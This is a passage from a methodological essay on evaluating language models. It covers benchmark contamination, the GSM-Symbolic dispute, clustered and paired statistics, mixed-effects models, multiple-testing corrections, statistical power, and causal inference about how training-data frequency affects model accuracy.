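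A drop in score on a new test also does not prove that a model memorised the old one. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, assuming that training on a text raises this probability. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a very high probability and had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on very similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. Either could lead to lower scores on a new test even if the model had never seen a GSM8K question.

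GSM-Symbolic alters existing problems on a large scale by changing names and numbers, which takes less work than writing new ones. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), light changes to GSM8K problems raised the rate of logical errors by 6% in Gemma 2 2B and 4% in a Mistral model, but lowered it by 2% in Phi-3 Mini. The Phi-3 Mini result appears to conflict with the drops that Zhang and colleagues found in the Phi family. One possible reason is that a model can still apply memorised solution steps when the numbers change, but has none to recall for an entirely new problem.

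However, new problems don't stay unseen. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest, and they had already exposed it to the developers of commercial models by sending it to those models. They held back a small number of extra problems that had passed every check, to test later whether the new set had leaked as well.

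## Statistical errors that create or hide an effect

When a matched test set shows a difference in accuracy, the researcher has to work out how much of it is due to chance. Careless statistical analysis can make chance variation look like an effect or hide a real one. The dispute over GSM-Symbolic, a collection of altered school maths problems, illustrates most of these errors.

### A hundred problems in fifty versions

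In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. In one of the original problems, a boy has 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the model has to work out how many of the rest are bouncy balls if there are no other toys. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants in 50 sets, each with one version of every problem.

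Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 88% of the originals but averaged 82.1% on the 50 sets, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers counted 21 models whose score on the originals lay on the high side of their variant scores, and suggested that GSM8K problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

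The significance test compared the average of the 50 scores with the score on the originals, which it treated as exact even though it is one score on one set of 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals, 5.9 points above its average on the 50 sets. Those 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.38 / √50 ≈ 0.48 points, and the drop is about 12 times as large. If the originals were a 51st set, their score would also vary by about 3.38 points. The drop is only 1.7 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 12.

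### When 5,000 answers are worth 196

Counting every variant as separate evidence leads to similar overconfidence. Fifty versions of the toy problem share their wording and their steps, so a model that solves one will probably solve most of the others. Statisticians call such groups clusters and measure the resemblance within them by the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if a model always gets every version of a template right or every version wrong. The number of independent items that would give the same precision is:

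effective number = items / (1 + (items per template − 1) × intraclass correlation)

If 5,000 items come from 100 templates and items from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of items is 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 196. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 196), or 2.9 points. A researcher who treated the items as independent would divide by 5,000 instead and report 0.6 points. Writing more variants would hardly help, because even with 1,000 variants of each template the effective number stays just under 200.

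The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the 21 open models. Gemma-2-27B-it got either every version right or every version wrong on 56 of the 100 templates.

Clusters are common in other tests too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Researchers can use a formula for clustered data, as Miller did, or repeatedly resample whole clusters and measure how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses resampling, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together.

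### The items are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would test people on a few dozen words, allow for differences between people but not between words, and then draw a conclusion about language in general, even though the result might hold only for those words.

The t-test on the 50 sets has the same weakness, because it treats the 100 originals as the only problems of interest. That would be fine for a claim about those exact problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a conclusion about reasoning, so they needed generalized accuracy.

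The fallacy is easy to commit with the handbook test. Suppose a tester prints six common and six rare leave figures on 40 pages each. If differences between individual figures, apart from frequency, shift accuracy with a standard deviation of 6 points, this variation alone gives the gap between the two groups a standard error of 6 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 3.5 points. Printing the same twelve figures on 4,000 pages would not reduce this error, because frequency is a property of the figure and the tester still has only twelve figures.

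Prompts raise the same problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals become less reliable as the number of items grows, because the intervals keep shrinking while the error from using one particular prompt does not. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that studies that collect one answer per prompt may get an unrepresentative answer if the model samples its output.

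### Comparing each item with its partner

While clustering makes data look more informative than they are, ignoring pairs throws information away. Suppose a model answers 200 matched pairs and gets 88% of the common versions and 80% of the rare ones right:

| | Rare version right | Rare version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common version right | 156 | 20 |
| Common version wrong | 4 | 20 |

The 156 pairs with two right answers and the 20 with two wrong ones don't favour either version. Only the other 24 pairs do, and 20 of them favour the common one. If frequency made no difference, they should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

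(20 − 4)² / (20 + 4) ≈ 10.7

A value this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. A researcher who treated the two versions as unrelated samples of 200 would get a z-score of about 2.2, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The unpaired test gives a weaker result from the same data because it includes the variation between easy and hard items, which pairing removes. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so 200 pairs from 20 templates would still need a correction for clustering.

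The first detailed critique of GSM-Symbolic, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025), could not pair answers by template because it had only the published averages. It therefore used Fisher's exact test, which compares two unrelated proportions. Only four of the 25 models differed significantly between originals and variants: Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8B did better.

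Two of those four results are doubtful because they look like copying errors. *GSM-Symbolic* lists the same variant score, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. The two versions of Llama3-8B also share a variant score. Długosz and colleagues later ran the base models themselves. Gemma-7B, which had the largest drop in *GSM-Symbolic*, scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the variants. Llama3-8B, which had the only significant improvement, fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

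Ivanova and colleagues also tested seven models together, one of each kind, so that closely related models wouldn't count twice. A one-sided test for a decline gave a p-value of 0.023 with the largest model of each kind and 0.039 with the smallest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.05 significant.) The team considers these results weak evidence that models in general do worse on the variants.

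In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a problem would solve it every time, whatever names it contained, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a draw with a fixed chance of success. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form, which is good evidence that it is inconsistent. But a model can be inconsistent without doing worse on average, and random slips would make it inconsistent even if it had never seen GSM8K.

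### A model of every answer

Długosz and colleagues had the individual answers, so they could keep the link between each original and its variants. They fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of interest while allowing groups of items to differ. In the usual notation, the fuller of their two versions is:

Correct ~ Variant + number size + (1 | template)

Written out as an equation, it is:

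log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × Variant + b₂ × number size + u(template)

*Correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The equation predicts the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a right answer to the probability of a wrong one. The log-odds can take any value, and each value converts to a probability between 0 and 1, so the equation can't predict an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. The constant b₀ sets the baseline.

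*Variant* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so b₁ is the change in log-odds from original to variant, and exp(b₁) is the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a right answer halve.

*Number size* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem. It is 5.1 for the toy problem, which has 62, 31, 8 and 9, and 7.4 for one of the variants, which has 238, 71, 47 and 30. For phi-2, another small Microsoft model, each extra point of number size multiplied the odds of success by 0.76, so the variant's larger numbers alone would cut those odds almost in half. On this variant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the wrong way round and reported that the problem contained an error.

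*(1 | template)* is a random intercept, which gives each template its own baseline. The software treats the 100 baselines as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution, rather than estimating each baseline separately. A hard template therefore lowers the expected accuracy on both the original and its variants, and b₁ reflects the remaining difference between them.

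Eight of the 20 language models showed a significant drop when the statistical model did not include number size. The table gives their results, including odds ratios before and after adjusting for number size.

| Model | Accuracy, originals → variants | p | p after Holm correction | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with number size | p with number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
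| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% → 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% → 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% → 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% → 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
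| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% → 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

Accounting for the link between originals and variants noticeably changes the p-value. For Gemma-2-9B, an unpaired test on the same two percentages gives about 0.11, while the statistical model with template baselines gives 0.024.

Adjusting for number size removed significance in four of the eight cases, but this doesn't mean that large numbers explain the drop in all four. In Phi-3.5-mini the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, which removes about half of the effect on the log-odds scale. In Gemma-2B it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the estimated effect remains even though the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. This is why it helps to compare the estimates as well as their significance.

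Arithmetic errors might account for a quarter of the 7.9-point drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues found in Gemma2-9B's accuracy on variants of GSM8K problems. They judged number size unimportant because the model does sums of up to four digits almost perfectly. They report that 98.9% of the individual calculations in its solutions were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the variants. If each solution takes four calculations, these rates would leave 95.7% of the original solutions and 93.4% of the variant solutions free of arithmetic errors, a difference of about 2 points.

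The evidence for phi-2 is more direct. Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Its accuracy was 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. So the largest drop in the table disappears when phi-2 doesn't have to calculate, which is hard to explain if it had simply memorised the original problems.

### When the effect itself varies

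A random intercept lets templates differ in difficulty but assumes that changing the numbers affects them all equally. This may be wrong, since larger numbers might cause more errors in a problem with long division but not in one about doubling. A random slope, written (1 + Variant | template), lets the effect differ between templates. Without it, a strong effect in a few templates can look like a reliable effect across all of them, because the statistical model counts 50 bad results from one template as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

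A random slope is worth considering for any grouping within which the property varies. In the handbook test, every page appears with both common and rare figures, so the effect of frequency can differ between pages. Each figure has only one frequency, so it can have an intercept but no slope for frequency:

Correct ~ frequency + (1 + frequency | page) + (1 | figure)

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives similar advice and recommends leaving the slopes out only if the software can't fit them. GSM-Symbolic has one original per template, which provides little information about how the effect differs between templates. Długosz and colleagues fitted intercepts only, but they refitted the model on 2,000 resamples of whole templates. If the effect depends heavily on a few templates, the estimate will vary a lot between resamples and the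 confidence interval will be wide.

Studies that combine several language models often also need a separate slope for each model. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested whether models judge people in moral dilemmas differently when the story is in Chinese. The average effect was close to zero because some models became more lenient and others harsher. *DEPART* (2026) reports a similar cancellation in the effect of splitting words into more tokens, which varies with each model's tokenizer. An intercept for each model wouldn't reveal either pattern.

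### Percentage points and odds

Whether one effect is larger than another can depend on the scale. Suppose rare wording lowers a strong model's accuracy from 95% to 90% and a weak model's from 60% to 50%. The weak model loses twice as many points. In log-odds, though, the strong model loses more:

ln(0.95 / 0.05) − ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 0.75

ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.41

The strong model now makes twice as many errors, while the weak one makes only 25% more. A paper could therefore use the same four numbers to report that better models are either less or more sensitive to rare wording.

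In the rerun of GSM-Symbolic, for example, Gemma-2-27B-it fell by 2.4 points, from 90.0% to 87.6%, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 fell by 5.0 points, from 38.0% to 33.0%. In log-odds, the two drops are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.22. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more wrong answers to expect, while log-odds are usually better for comparing models with very different accuracies. A claim that an effect is larger in one group than in another is safest when it holds on both scales.

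Odds ratios from a mixed-effects model need care because they can differ from those calculated from overall accuracy. Phi-2's accuracies of 60.0% and 39.7% give an odds ratio of 0.44, but the table shows 0.23. Both are correct. The 0.23 describes the change within a typical template, whereas the overall accuracies also include templates that phi-2 nearly always solves or nearly always fails, where accuracy can hardly change.

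### Testing twenty models at once

With a threshold of 0.05, a test on a model with no real effect is significant 5% of the time. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Długosz and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the 20 p-values by 20, the next by 19, and so on, and raises any result that falls below the previous corrected value to match it. The correction raises Phi-3.5-mini's p-value from 0.013 to about 0.25, and only phi-2's result remains significant.

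The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. On these 20 p-values, it also leaves only phi-2 significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including those the researcher might prefer not to report.

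The other seven drops may still be real. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 20 models, but there were eight, and 19 of the 20 models did at least slightly worse on the variants. After the correction, phi-2 is the only individual model for which we can be confident that the drop is real. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain unusually easy numbers, every model would do better on them, so 19 declines are much weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be.

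### What a hundred originals can detect

A defender of the original study could fairly reply that a test with 100 problems has little power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect. Critics who find no significant drop therefore haven't shown that there isn't one.

The smallest effect that a test will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold is 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for that to happen in 80% of repetitions. In the original study, most models' scores varied by 2 to 4 points from one set of 100 to another. With a standard error of 3 points, the smallest detectable drop is 8.4 points. If the true drop were 5 points, the test would detect it less than 40% of the time.

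Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 7.1 points (p = 0.078). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.07, so the data are compatible with both a severe loss and no loss.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. If the true drop is 5 points and the standard error is 3, only observed drops of about 5.9 points or more are significant, and these would average about 8 points. Apart from phi-2, the significant drops in the table range from 6.9 to 8.5 points, so some of them probably overestimate the true drop.

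Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / (smallest effect of interest)²

A standard error of 3 points with 100 templates implies a variance of 0.09 per template. Detecting a 5-point drop would then take about 280 templates, and a 3-point drop about 780. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, enough for either. Writing five variants of each of 1,000 problems would have been better than writing 50 variants of each of 100, although it would have meant preparing ten times as many templates.

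Collecting several answers to each question helps when the model samples its answers at random. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repetition can waste money. Messing asked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three times each with the same prompt. The error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as when he used a small pilot run to decide how to divide the same budget between questions, prompts and repetitions. Where no formula fits the design, a researcher can simulate the planned experiment with an assumed effect and count how often the analysis detects that effect.

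To show that an effect is absent or trivial, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how small an effect must be to be unimportant, then checks whether all the plausible values lie within that limit. Gemma-7B's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but its variant sets varied by 3.5 points, so a 90% interval runs from a drop of about 6 points to a gain of about 5. The result therefore can't rule out a 5-point drop.

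### Choosing items and prompts after seeing the results

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on both the common and the rare versions of a set of items, with a correlation of 0.5 between its two results on each item. A researcher keeps only the items the model "can do", defined as those on which it got the common version right. Its accuracy is now 100% on the common versions by construction, but 90% on the rare versions, because some of the successes on the common versions were lucky. The selection has created a 10-point difference between versions on which the model was equally accurate.

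This affects the reply by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which looked at renamed versions of problems that Gemma2-9B had solved. Any model that sometimes makes mistakes will score lower on the renamed problems than on the originals, which were chosen because the model had solved them, even if the new names make no difference. A fair comparison would select problems using a separate test, such as a third version of each problem.

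Filters can also have a large effect. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports results on reworded GSM8K problems under six settings of a strictness filter. Grok 3's accuracy fell by 1.1% with no filter (p = 0.17) and by 14.0% at the strictest setting (p = 0.0035). Because the paper gives all six results, readers can judge the filter's effect, which they couldn't do if it gave only the strictest.

Researchers have the same freedom when choosing prompts. If a researcher tries ten prompts, the true effect is zero, and the measured effect varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the largest of the ten measurements will average about 4.6 points. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data, which found that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects by picking the model and prompt. The risk varies between tasks.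 In Messing's own MMLU experiment, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

Even the choice of statistical method can change which results are significant. Długosz and colleagues first fitted each model once, used the standard formula for p-values, and found ten significant results, one of them from a fit that had failed. They then switched to resampling, partly because reviewers asked for further checks, and found eight. They report both versions. Researchers can remove most of this freedom to choose by fixing the items, prompts, exclusions and main analysis before seeing any results, and can report anything chosen later as exploratory.

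### The dispute in newer models

The 2024 models are now old. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini and two later models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same 100 problems, changing them by degrees instead of making a single kind of change. Distracting material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger models largely handled new formats and paraphrases.

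The most dramatic result in the original study came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that shouldn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse. Sampling error can't explain drops of this size, but a significance test can't show whether the remarks were truly irrelevant.

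A rerun in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on newly written distractions, because the originals had never been released. Accuracy again fell sharply. Another language model then classified the added remark as clearly irrelevant in only 117 of the 945 usable questions. It excluded, for example, a remark that an item had cost €12 the month before, which might leave a reader unsure which price to use. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero. A sample of 117 could easily miss a drop of 5 points but would be unlikely to miss one of 30.

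## From a difference in accuracy to a claim about cause

A difference in accuracy that passes every statistical check is still only a difference between test items. A tester might change the leave figure on a handbook page from 20 to 17 and find that the model makes more errors. The new figure is rarer in the training data, but it also differs from the old one in other ways, and the tester hasn't changed how often either figure appears in that data.

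The central difficulty is that rare words also differ from common ones in other ways. They tend to have narrower meanings, split into more tokens and appear in different kinds of text. Suppose a model fails when "procurator" replaces "man", as in White and Arase's early test sentences, only because the tokenizer breaks the rarer word into pieces. The test-input claim holds, but the training-data claim would be false, because a new model with the same tokenizer could fail just as often after training on text that contains "procurator" about a thousand times as often.

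Such properties often go together. *UOL@IDEM at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) describes a system that predicts how hard English words are for learners with different first languages. It usually did best on words whose frequency, form, meaning and predictability in context all indicated a similar level of difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles with three clues and one answer. Accuracy correlated at 0.45 with the frequency of the answer, 0.38 with the number of entries on the disambiguation page behind the puzzle, and 0.25 with Wikipedia page views. The correlations alone don't show which of these, if any, makes a puzzle easier.

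### Drawing the causes

Researchers can make their assumptions explicit in a causal graph, where an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, build such graphs from three patterns:

- **Chain:** frequency → knowledge → accuracy. Knowledge is a mediator, a step through which frequency has its effect.
- **Fork:** frequency ← difficulty → accuracy. Difficulty is a confounder. If people write about easy sums more often, and models get easy sums right more often, frequency and accuracy will rise together even if frequency has no effect.
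- **Collider:** rarity → failure ← bad wording. Rarity and bad wording can both make a model fail a question, but neither causes the other.

A back-door path is a route between the supposed cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause, as the fork does. To estimate the effect of frequency, researchers have to block every such path without blocking the chains.

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones correctly, whatever their frequency, and that easy items are more common in text:

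| | Easy items | Hard items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common material | 75% of items, 90% right | 25% of items, 50% right | 80% |
| Rare material | 25% of items, 90% right | 75% of items, 50% right | 60% |

The overall gap is 20 points, but it vanishes when the researcher compares easy items with easy items and hard with hard. The back-door formula turns that comparison into a single estimate:

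P(correct | do(common)) = Σ P(correct | common, difficulty = z) × P(difficulty = z)

The sum runs over the levels of difficulty, z, and do(common) means that someone makes the material common rather than observing that it is. If the test has as many common items as rare ones, half the items are easy. The formula then gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for both common and rare material, so the estimated effect is zero.

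A researcher who can't measure a confounder can still ask how strong it would have to be. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) derives the bias for a similar case, in which hard problems make a model less likely both to use a concept and to answer correctly. Applied to the table, the calculation is:

false gap = (75% − 25%) × (90 − 50 points) = 20 points

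If easy items made up 60% of the common material and 40% of the rare, difficulty would account for only 8 points.

Controlling for more variables can add bias, because controlling for a collider creates a link that wasn't there. Cinelli and colleagues give an example from medicine. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight the relationship reverses. A plausible reason is that low birth weight in a non-smoker's baby must have another cause, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

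The same thing can happen in a benchmark that keeps only the questions an older model got wrong. The older model will have failed some because the material was rare and others because the wording was bad, so the remaining questions about common material will be unusually badly worded. A newer model may do no better on them than on the questions about rare material, which would hide a real effect of frequency.

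### Estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used a causal graph to estimate how a model's answers would change if its training text were different, without training it again. They gave models sentences with a blank, such as "Barack Obama was born in …", and tested three hypotheses about how the models fill it:

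- **Exact match:** the model completes a sentence that appeared in its training text.
- **Pattern and object:** the model gives the place that appears most often with "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.
- **Subject and object:** the model gives the place that appears most often with Obama, which in their example is Chicago, and ignores the word "born".

The researchers tested 32 models of the BERT type, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Twenty-five were versions of BERT trained on the same data from different random starting points. The researchers trained their own version of RoBERTa because the original's training text wasn't public. With this replacement, all 32 models had been trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the researchers could count sentences in the training text of each one.

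Their graph runs from facts about the world, through sentences and co-occurrence counts, to the training text, the model and its answer. The graph determined what they had to hold fixed to test each hypothesis. For the exact-match hypothesis, they adjusted for the wording, whether the statement was true, and how often the subject and object appeared together. For the pattern-object hypothesis, they adjusted for whether the complete sentence appeared in the training text. For the subject-object hypothesis, they adjusted for the number of sentences containing both, sorted into five bands. They then compared the object that appears most often with a subject to the second most frequent one, keeping the subject and the wording the same.

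To check whether models ignore the wording, the researchers also wrote 194 patterns that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. In one example, the model completes "Paris is not the capital of …" with "France". In another, the wording does affect the answer, as the model completes "Safari is a product of …" with "Apple" but "Safari was sold to …" with "Boeing".

The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. For example, the 18.54 for BERT-base means that the model would be about 19 points more likely to give an object as its answer if that object became the one most often mentioned with the subject.

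| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 versions of BERT (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes (range) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

As a control, the researchers ran the same analysis on untrained models with random weights. The subject-and-object effect stayed within half a point of zero, but the pattern-and-object effect reached 3.58 points, so ALBERT's lowest figure of 3.10 may be noise.

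The effects differed widely between kinds of fact, which the averages don't show. In the 25 versions of BERT, the subject-and-object effect was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals, but only 1.93 points for places of birth. The Obama example therefore illustrates a shortcut that these models hardly used for birthplaces.

RoBERTa's results are nearly the reverse of BERT's, although both learned from the same text. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the training task may explain the difference, since BERT and ALBERT also learned to judge how sentences relate to each other. Whatever the reason, the effect of a text depends on how a model learns from it, so a claim about the effect of training data should also specify the training method.

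All the estimates rely on a graph that the researchers drew themselves and revised until they agreed. They acknowledge that the method assumes they have observed every variable affecting both the supposed cause and the outcome, which is a strong assumption and cannot be tested. The subject-and-object adjustment omits one such variable, how common each object's name is overall. "France" is a common word, which makes it more likely to be the country mentioned most with Paris, and a model biased towards common words would favour it whatever the subject.

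The five bands are also coarse. "Paris" appears with "France" in 31,535 sentences and with "Germany" in 3,042, but both counts fall in the top band. The estimate therefore mixes the effect of ranking first with the effect of a count about ten times as large. The researchers did not calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn their results, leaving that to later work.

### Selecting a property or imposing it

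With artificial languages, researchers can compare a correlation with the result of actually changing the training text. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, generated text with probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states at random and print a symbol at each step. Because they knew the correct probability of every next symbol, they could measure exactly how far a trained network's predictions were from it.

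They studied the effect of frequency in two ways. To select for frequency, they generated a corpus from each of many automata, trained networks on each corpus, and compared the error on a symbol with the number of times it happened to occur. Studies that correlate errors with word counts in natural text do much the same. To impose a frequency, they forced the automata to produce corpora in which the symbol occurred a chosen number of times.

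The answers can differ because an automaton that rarely prints a symbol usually has other unusual properties. In the paper's simplest example, the automaton generates two kinds of string, and changing how often it generates one kind also changes the average string length.

In the largest experiment, which used random automata with 50 states, the two methods gave opposite trends at low counts. When the researchers set the count themselves, the error fell as the symbol became more frequent. When they selected by count, the error rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times, then fell. It rose at first because the automata that naturally produced few examples were easier to learn. Anyone relying on selection would have wrongly concluded that extra examples at first make a symbol harder to learn.

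In another experiment, the researchers kept the layout of one automaton fixed and varied only its probabilities. At low counts, the errors from the two methods differed by a factor of about ten or more at three of the eight states shown. At another state, the two curves ran nearly parallel. A researcher therefore can't correct a correlation by a standard amount.

The corpora had only 500 or 2,000 strings, and the researchers trained each type of network at only one size. The experiment shows that selection can seriously mislead, but not that it misleads by a factor of ten in natural text. Imposing a count can also change other properties of the corpus. For example, forcing more of one symbol into 500 strings will usually make the strings longer. Anyone who makes a claim about training data therefore has to specify how the extra examples get into the text and what, if anything, they replace.

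### When a control removes the effect

To hold difficulty fixed, researchers have to measure it, and a convenient measure is how many other models get an item right. But those models probably learned from similar text. If they fail on rare items because the items are rare, adjusting for their accuracy removes the effect the researchers want to measure, a problem called over-adjustment.

Suppose that "easy" in the earlier table now means "other models get it right", and that they get it right because the web covers the material well. Frequency then affects accuracy through what models learn, so the whole 20-point gap is a real effect of frequency, but comparing easy items with easy items still reduces it to zero. The numbers are the same under either interpretation, so no statistical test on them can show whether the adjustment is correct. That depends on whether difficulty affects frequency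 or frequency affects difficulty.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) used this measure in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, which tests whether models abandon a correct answer when the prompt attributes a wrong one to a source such as a subject expert. They rated each question's difficulty for a model by how many of the other three models answered it correctly. Correctness correlated at 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models. On easy questions, models switched to the wrong answer 6.6% of the time in English and 16.1% in four Indian languages. On hard questions, the rates were 27.8% and 44.8%.

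They make no causal claim about language, so the measure does little harm there. It would be a poor control for studying the effect of scarce Hindi training text, because all four models may have seen far less Hindi than English, and that could be one reason the Hindi questions are hard for them.

Controlling for a variable can cause this problem even if the variable isn't a mediator. Cinelli and colleagues explain that controlling for an effect of a mediator partly controls for the mediator. Another model's accuracy roughly indicates what any model could learn from the web. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents relevant to a question was highly correlated across separately collected corpora, so using a model from a different developer doesn't avoid the problem.

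Over-adjustment can also exaggerate or reverse an effect. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulate a study of education and breast cancer in which more education raises the risk by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking increases the estimate to 13 points, because educated women in the simulation smoke less, which offsets most of the risk that education adds in other ways.

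Something similar could happen with the handbook. A famous company's name might help a model understand the page but also make it more likely to answer from memory. If the two effects cancelled out, fame would make no difference to accuracy. A researcher who adjusted for reliance on memory would find only the benefit and might report that fame makes models more accurate.

It is safer to measure difficulty by things the training text can't affect, such as the number of steps in a problem or the length of the page. Human accuracy is less suitable when people answer from memory, because people, like models, see common facts more often. When it is unclear whether an adjustment is right, researchers can report the result with and without it and state which causal graph each version assumes.

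### Arguing that an error comes from pretraining

Many studies don't attempt this kind of adjustment and infer a cause from the pattern of errors. McKenna and colleagues found two biases in entailment tasks, one towards remembered statements and one towards inferences from rarer to more common wording, and say their results establish that both originate in pretraining.

One of their arguments is that LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM all show both biases, so a peculiarity of one developer's model is unlikely to be the cause. But besides pretraining, the models also shared the transformer architecture and took the same test. The researchers also put four worked examples in the prompts, because without examples the models did little better than guessing. A flaw in the test or an effect of the examples could therefore appear in all three models.

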